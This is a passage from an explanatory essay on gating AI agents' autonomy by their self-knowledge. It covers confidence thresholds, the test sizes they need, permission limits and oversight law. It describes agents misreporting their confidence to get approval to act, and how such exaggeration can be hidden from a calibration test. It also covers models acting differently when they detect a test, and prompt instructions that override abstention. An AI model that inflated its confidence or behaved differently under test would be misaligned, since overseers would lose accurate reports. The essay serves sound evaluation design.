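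GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. With cases picked at random, either system would have had to send about 48% to reach the same five-point margin. Using confidence figures to pick cases therefore reduced reviewing by roughly twice as much for Sonnet 5 as for GPT-5.4, a difference that an outcome gate would not have detected.

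However, no clinician reviewed these cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which means that no threshold could raise the combined reliability above 90%. Ji and colleagues note that the same warning can prompt a useful check, go unnoticed or encourage too much trust, depending on the interface and the workflow, so each hospital would have to measure the effect for itself. The pass mark also applies to the agent and the clinician together, so a system whose confidence estimates are useless could still qualify by sending more cases to review. The procedure is therefore a properly tested confidence gate, and a full self-knowledge gate would add requirements for the agent itself.

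### A sample gate

A self-knowledge gate could have four requirements. The numbers are illustrative, and a company would choose its own based on how serious a mistake would be.

- **Few confident failures.** The agent gets at most 1% of the tasks it completes without asking wrong.
- **Enough discrimination.** Its confidence has an AUROC of at least 0.8.
- **Little needless escalation.** It asks for help on at most 20% of the tasks it could have done alone.
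- **Separate results for each domain.** An agent that passes on refunds gains no freedom to close accounts.

The gate tests both an agent's stated confidence and its decisions because an agent can judge itself well and still act badly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly lists confidence calibration and error monitoring separately from error correction. Testers need separate results for each domain because Wang found that calibration in one domain hardly carries over to another. To measure unnecessary requests for help, they would have the agent finish every task in a sandbox, even after it had asked for help.

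Each requirement rules out one way an agent could pass without self-knowledge. Suppose three agents receive the same 400 tasks and each can solve 300 of them. Two report 75% confidence on every task. The third reports 95% confidence on the tasks it does alone and 50% on those it escalates.

| Agent | Tasks done alone | Wrong among those | ECE | AUROC | Needless escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
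| Always 75%, asks about everything | 0 | none | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Always 75%, attempts everything | 400 | 25% | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Selective | 250 | 0.8% | 0.08 | 0.90 | 17% |

A gate that limited only confident failures would pass the agent that does nothing. A gate that tested only calibration would rank both of the useless agents above the selective one. Chen and colleagues met the first problem when they tuned the software around an agent. Rewarding only correct refusals reduced the agent's useful work, and they saw this only when they also scored the tasks it could have solved.

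The discrimination requirement is unreliable when an agent rarely fails. If an agent fails only one task in 400, its AUROC depends entirely on how confident it was about that task, so an excellent agent could miss the required score by bad luck. Testers would need a second, harder set of tasks to measure discrimination. They could still use the ordinary set to measure how often the agent fails or asks unnecessarily in normal work.

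### How many tasks a test needs

The selective agent's failure rate of 0.8% looks like a pass, but it got 2 tasks wrong out of 250. At 95% confidence, its true rate could be as high as about 2.5%. Even a perfect score proves less than it seems to. If an agent has a confident failure rate of $x$, its chance of getting through 300 unassisted tasks without a failure is $(1-x)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that such a result leaves plausible:

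$$(1-x)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.01$$

Zero failures in 300 tasks shows only that the agent's failure rate is probably below about 1%. The escalation rule weighs the harm of an error against the harm of asking, so that limit is good enough when a mistake does no more than 100 times the harm of a question. Deleting a live database does far more harm than that. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure.

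These must also be tasks that the agent did alone. An agent that escalates 40% of its work would need 500 tasks to complete 300 alone, so testing it in ten domains would take 5,000 tasks.

A strict test also rejects good agents. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. Bad agents sometimes pass by luck, and more chances make this more likely. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% in each of ten domains has about a 40% chance of a perfect score in at least one of them. Developers can likewise improve their chances by submitting slightly different versions until one passes.

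*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in simulations of a gate that decides whether to accept an agent's changes to itself. Correcting for an overoptimistic evaluator could block changes that only appeared to be improvements, but with too few audited cases the gate often could not reach a decision.

### How a confidence gate rewards exaggeration

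A confidence gate can spoil the confidence it depends on. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent that earns a reward $w_A$ when it gets approval to act and pays a Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence, weighted by $w_C$. Suppose the gate opens at a confidence of $\tau$ and the agent's true chance of success is $p$, which is lower. Reporting $\tau$ instead of $p$ raises the expected penalty by $w_C(\tau-p)^2$ but wins the reward for acting. Exaggerating therefore pays whenever

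$$w_A > w_C\,(\tau-p)^2$$

With a threshold of 90% and a true chance of success of 80%, the penalty has to weigh more than 100 times as much as the reward to keep the agent honest. With a true chance of 89%, it has to weigh more than 10,000 times as much. So however heavy the penalty, the agent still gains by exaggerating on tasks where its true chance is below the threshold but close enough to it.

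An agent could also hide its exaggerated confidence from a calibration test. If half its tasks had an 80% chance of success and the other half had a 100% chance, it could report 90% confidence on all of them. It would succeed 90% of the time overall, so its calibration error would be zero. A test of discrimination would reveal the problem, because the agent would report the same confidence for both kinds of task despite their different success rates.

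The result applies to agents whose training or selection rewards them for acting. Lovén and colleagues confirmed the effect by using such a reward to choose among several answers from open models, so it is not yet known how strongly training on long tasks would produce it.

They suggest two remedies. One is to bind the agent in advance to a verifiable rule that passes tasks below the threshold to a competent helper. The other is to take the confidence estimate from a separate critic that gains nothing when the agent acts. The second is easy to add to existing software, but the gate then tests the critic's knowledge of the agent rather than the agent's self-knowledge.

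### When conditions change after the test

An agent may do worse on the job than on a test of self-knowledge, because trained confidence often becomes less accurate outside its training domain. Chatrath and colleagues split one collection of cases at random, so their test measures how a threshold performs on similar patients, not at another hospital.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes tying each permission to the evidence that justifies it and withdrawing the permission when that evidence no longer applies. For example, if a company tested a trading agent in calm markets and prices later begin to swing violently, the agent's limits shrink or a human must approve each trade, even though the agent hasn't changed. The system also numbers each version of the agent's authority. If it approves an order under version 41 and then cuts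 the trading limit while the order is still in a queue, the current version becomes 42, and the software that submits orders rejects the old approval.

Continuous authorization decides how long a pass remains valid, and it can use any of the three kinds of evidence. Shajari tested it only in simulated trading, where the software followed its rules. Someone also has to list the relevant conditions beforehand, so a change that nobody anticipated may not trigger anything.

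A model may also detect that it is being tested and ask more questions than it would in real work. Private tests by an outside certifier are harder to memorize, but they don't look any more like real work. It is better to keep auditing a random sample of the agent's real actions after the fact, since the agent cannot predict which ones an auditor will choose. These audits also need the sample sizes given above, and they are expensive when only a skilled person can judge the result.

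Chatrath and colleagues recommend rerunning the agent and repeating the qualification after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles. A company can reuse the old records if it changes only the target or its assumptions about costs and reviewers. If it changes how it scores the work, it can rescore the old runs, provided the records contain enough information. If a full test takes thousands of tasks, a company that updates its agent every month will want a shorter one. But zero failures in 50 tasks can only rule out failure rates above about 6%. A short test can still catch a serious decline. If it finds none, the company could restore the agent's autonomy in stages as results from the new version accumulate.

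### Instructions that override self-knowledge

Changing a model's instructions can matter as much as changing the model. In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) gave 11 models 291 tasks that tested whether they could recognise unanswerable questions, ask about ambiguous requests and find errors in draft solutions. Kumar then added instructions that worked against each skill, such as "Answer ALL questions" and "Do not refuse".

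These instructions significantly lowered the scores of eight models, by 6 to 27 percentage points, when the rest of the prompt was harmless. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell furthest, from 84% to 58%. Other versions of the prompt threatened the model with shutdown or replacement, but the threats had almost no effect without the instructions.

The result looks more like a failure of control than of monitoring, so Kumar's description of it as a collapse of metacognition is probably too strong. The instructions forbid the behaviour that earns points, so a model may detect that a question has no answer and still follow them. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received both a threat and the instructions, its score on unanswerable questions fell from 100% to 16%, but it did as well as before on answerable ones.

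For an agent's owner, the result is the same, because users receive confident answers to questions that have no answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept nearly all of their overall scores, but with the threat and the instructions together, their scores on the ambiguous requests fell by 20 and 14 points respectively. Companies write similar instructions for ordinary reasons, such as telling a customer-service agent never to turn a customer away. A gate should therefore test an agent with the exact prompt it will be deployed with, and any later change to that prompt should count as an update.

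### Whether limits on permissions are simpler

A company could skip these tests and instead restrict what the agent can do. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) recommends this for fields such as drug manufacturing, where companies already have formal models of their procedures. In this design, the procedure determines which steps the agent can take at each point. If a case needs a manager's approval before it closes, the agent has no way to close it until the manager approves.

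Such limits, like Wang's routing and other outside checks, work even if the system has no self-knowledge. They suit irreversible actions that a company can list in advance. They also don't depend on a sample of test results, and they still apply after a model update.

But an agent can also get a permitted step wrong. Rombach and colleagues give the example of an agent that classifies a manufacturing fault as minor, major or critical, where a critical fault must be reported to the regulator. Software can confirm that the agent chose one of the three categories, but not that it chose the right one. They therefore propose adding a confidence gate that would send an uncertain classification to a person, even if the task normally counts as low-risk. They leave the gate's design to future research, and it would need the same testing as any other.

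### Laws and company policies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it sets no test of self-knowledge. As Khan and Kumar K S summarise it, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its outputs and decide not to use them. Rombach and colleagues argue that the article legally requires calibrated autonomy, because oversight must be proportionate to the risk. That reading is generous, since a company could probably also comply by having a person approve every important decision, however poorly the agent knew its limits. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

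The company policies that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* discusses are about capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 set risk thresholds partly by whether a model can complete certain tasks on its own, such as AI research. Neither version makes an agent's autonomy depend on how well it judges its own limits. The essay predates the companies' 2026 policies, so it doesn't show what they now require. Weber and Taneja mention newer guidance, Singapore's 2026 governance framework for AI agents, but describe such frameworks as too general to specify when an agent should gain or lose autonomy.
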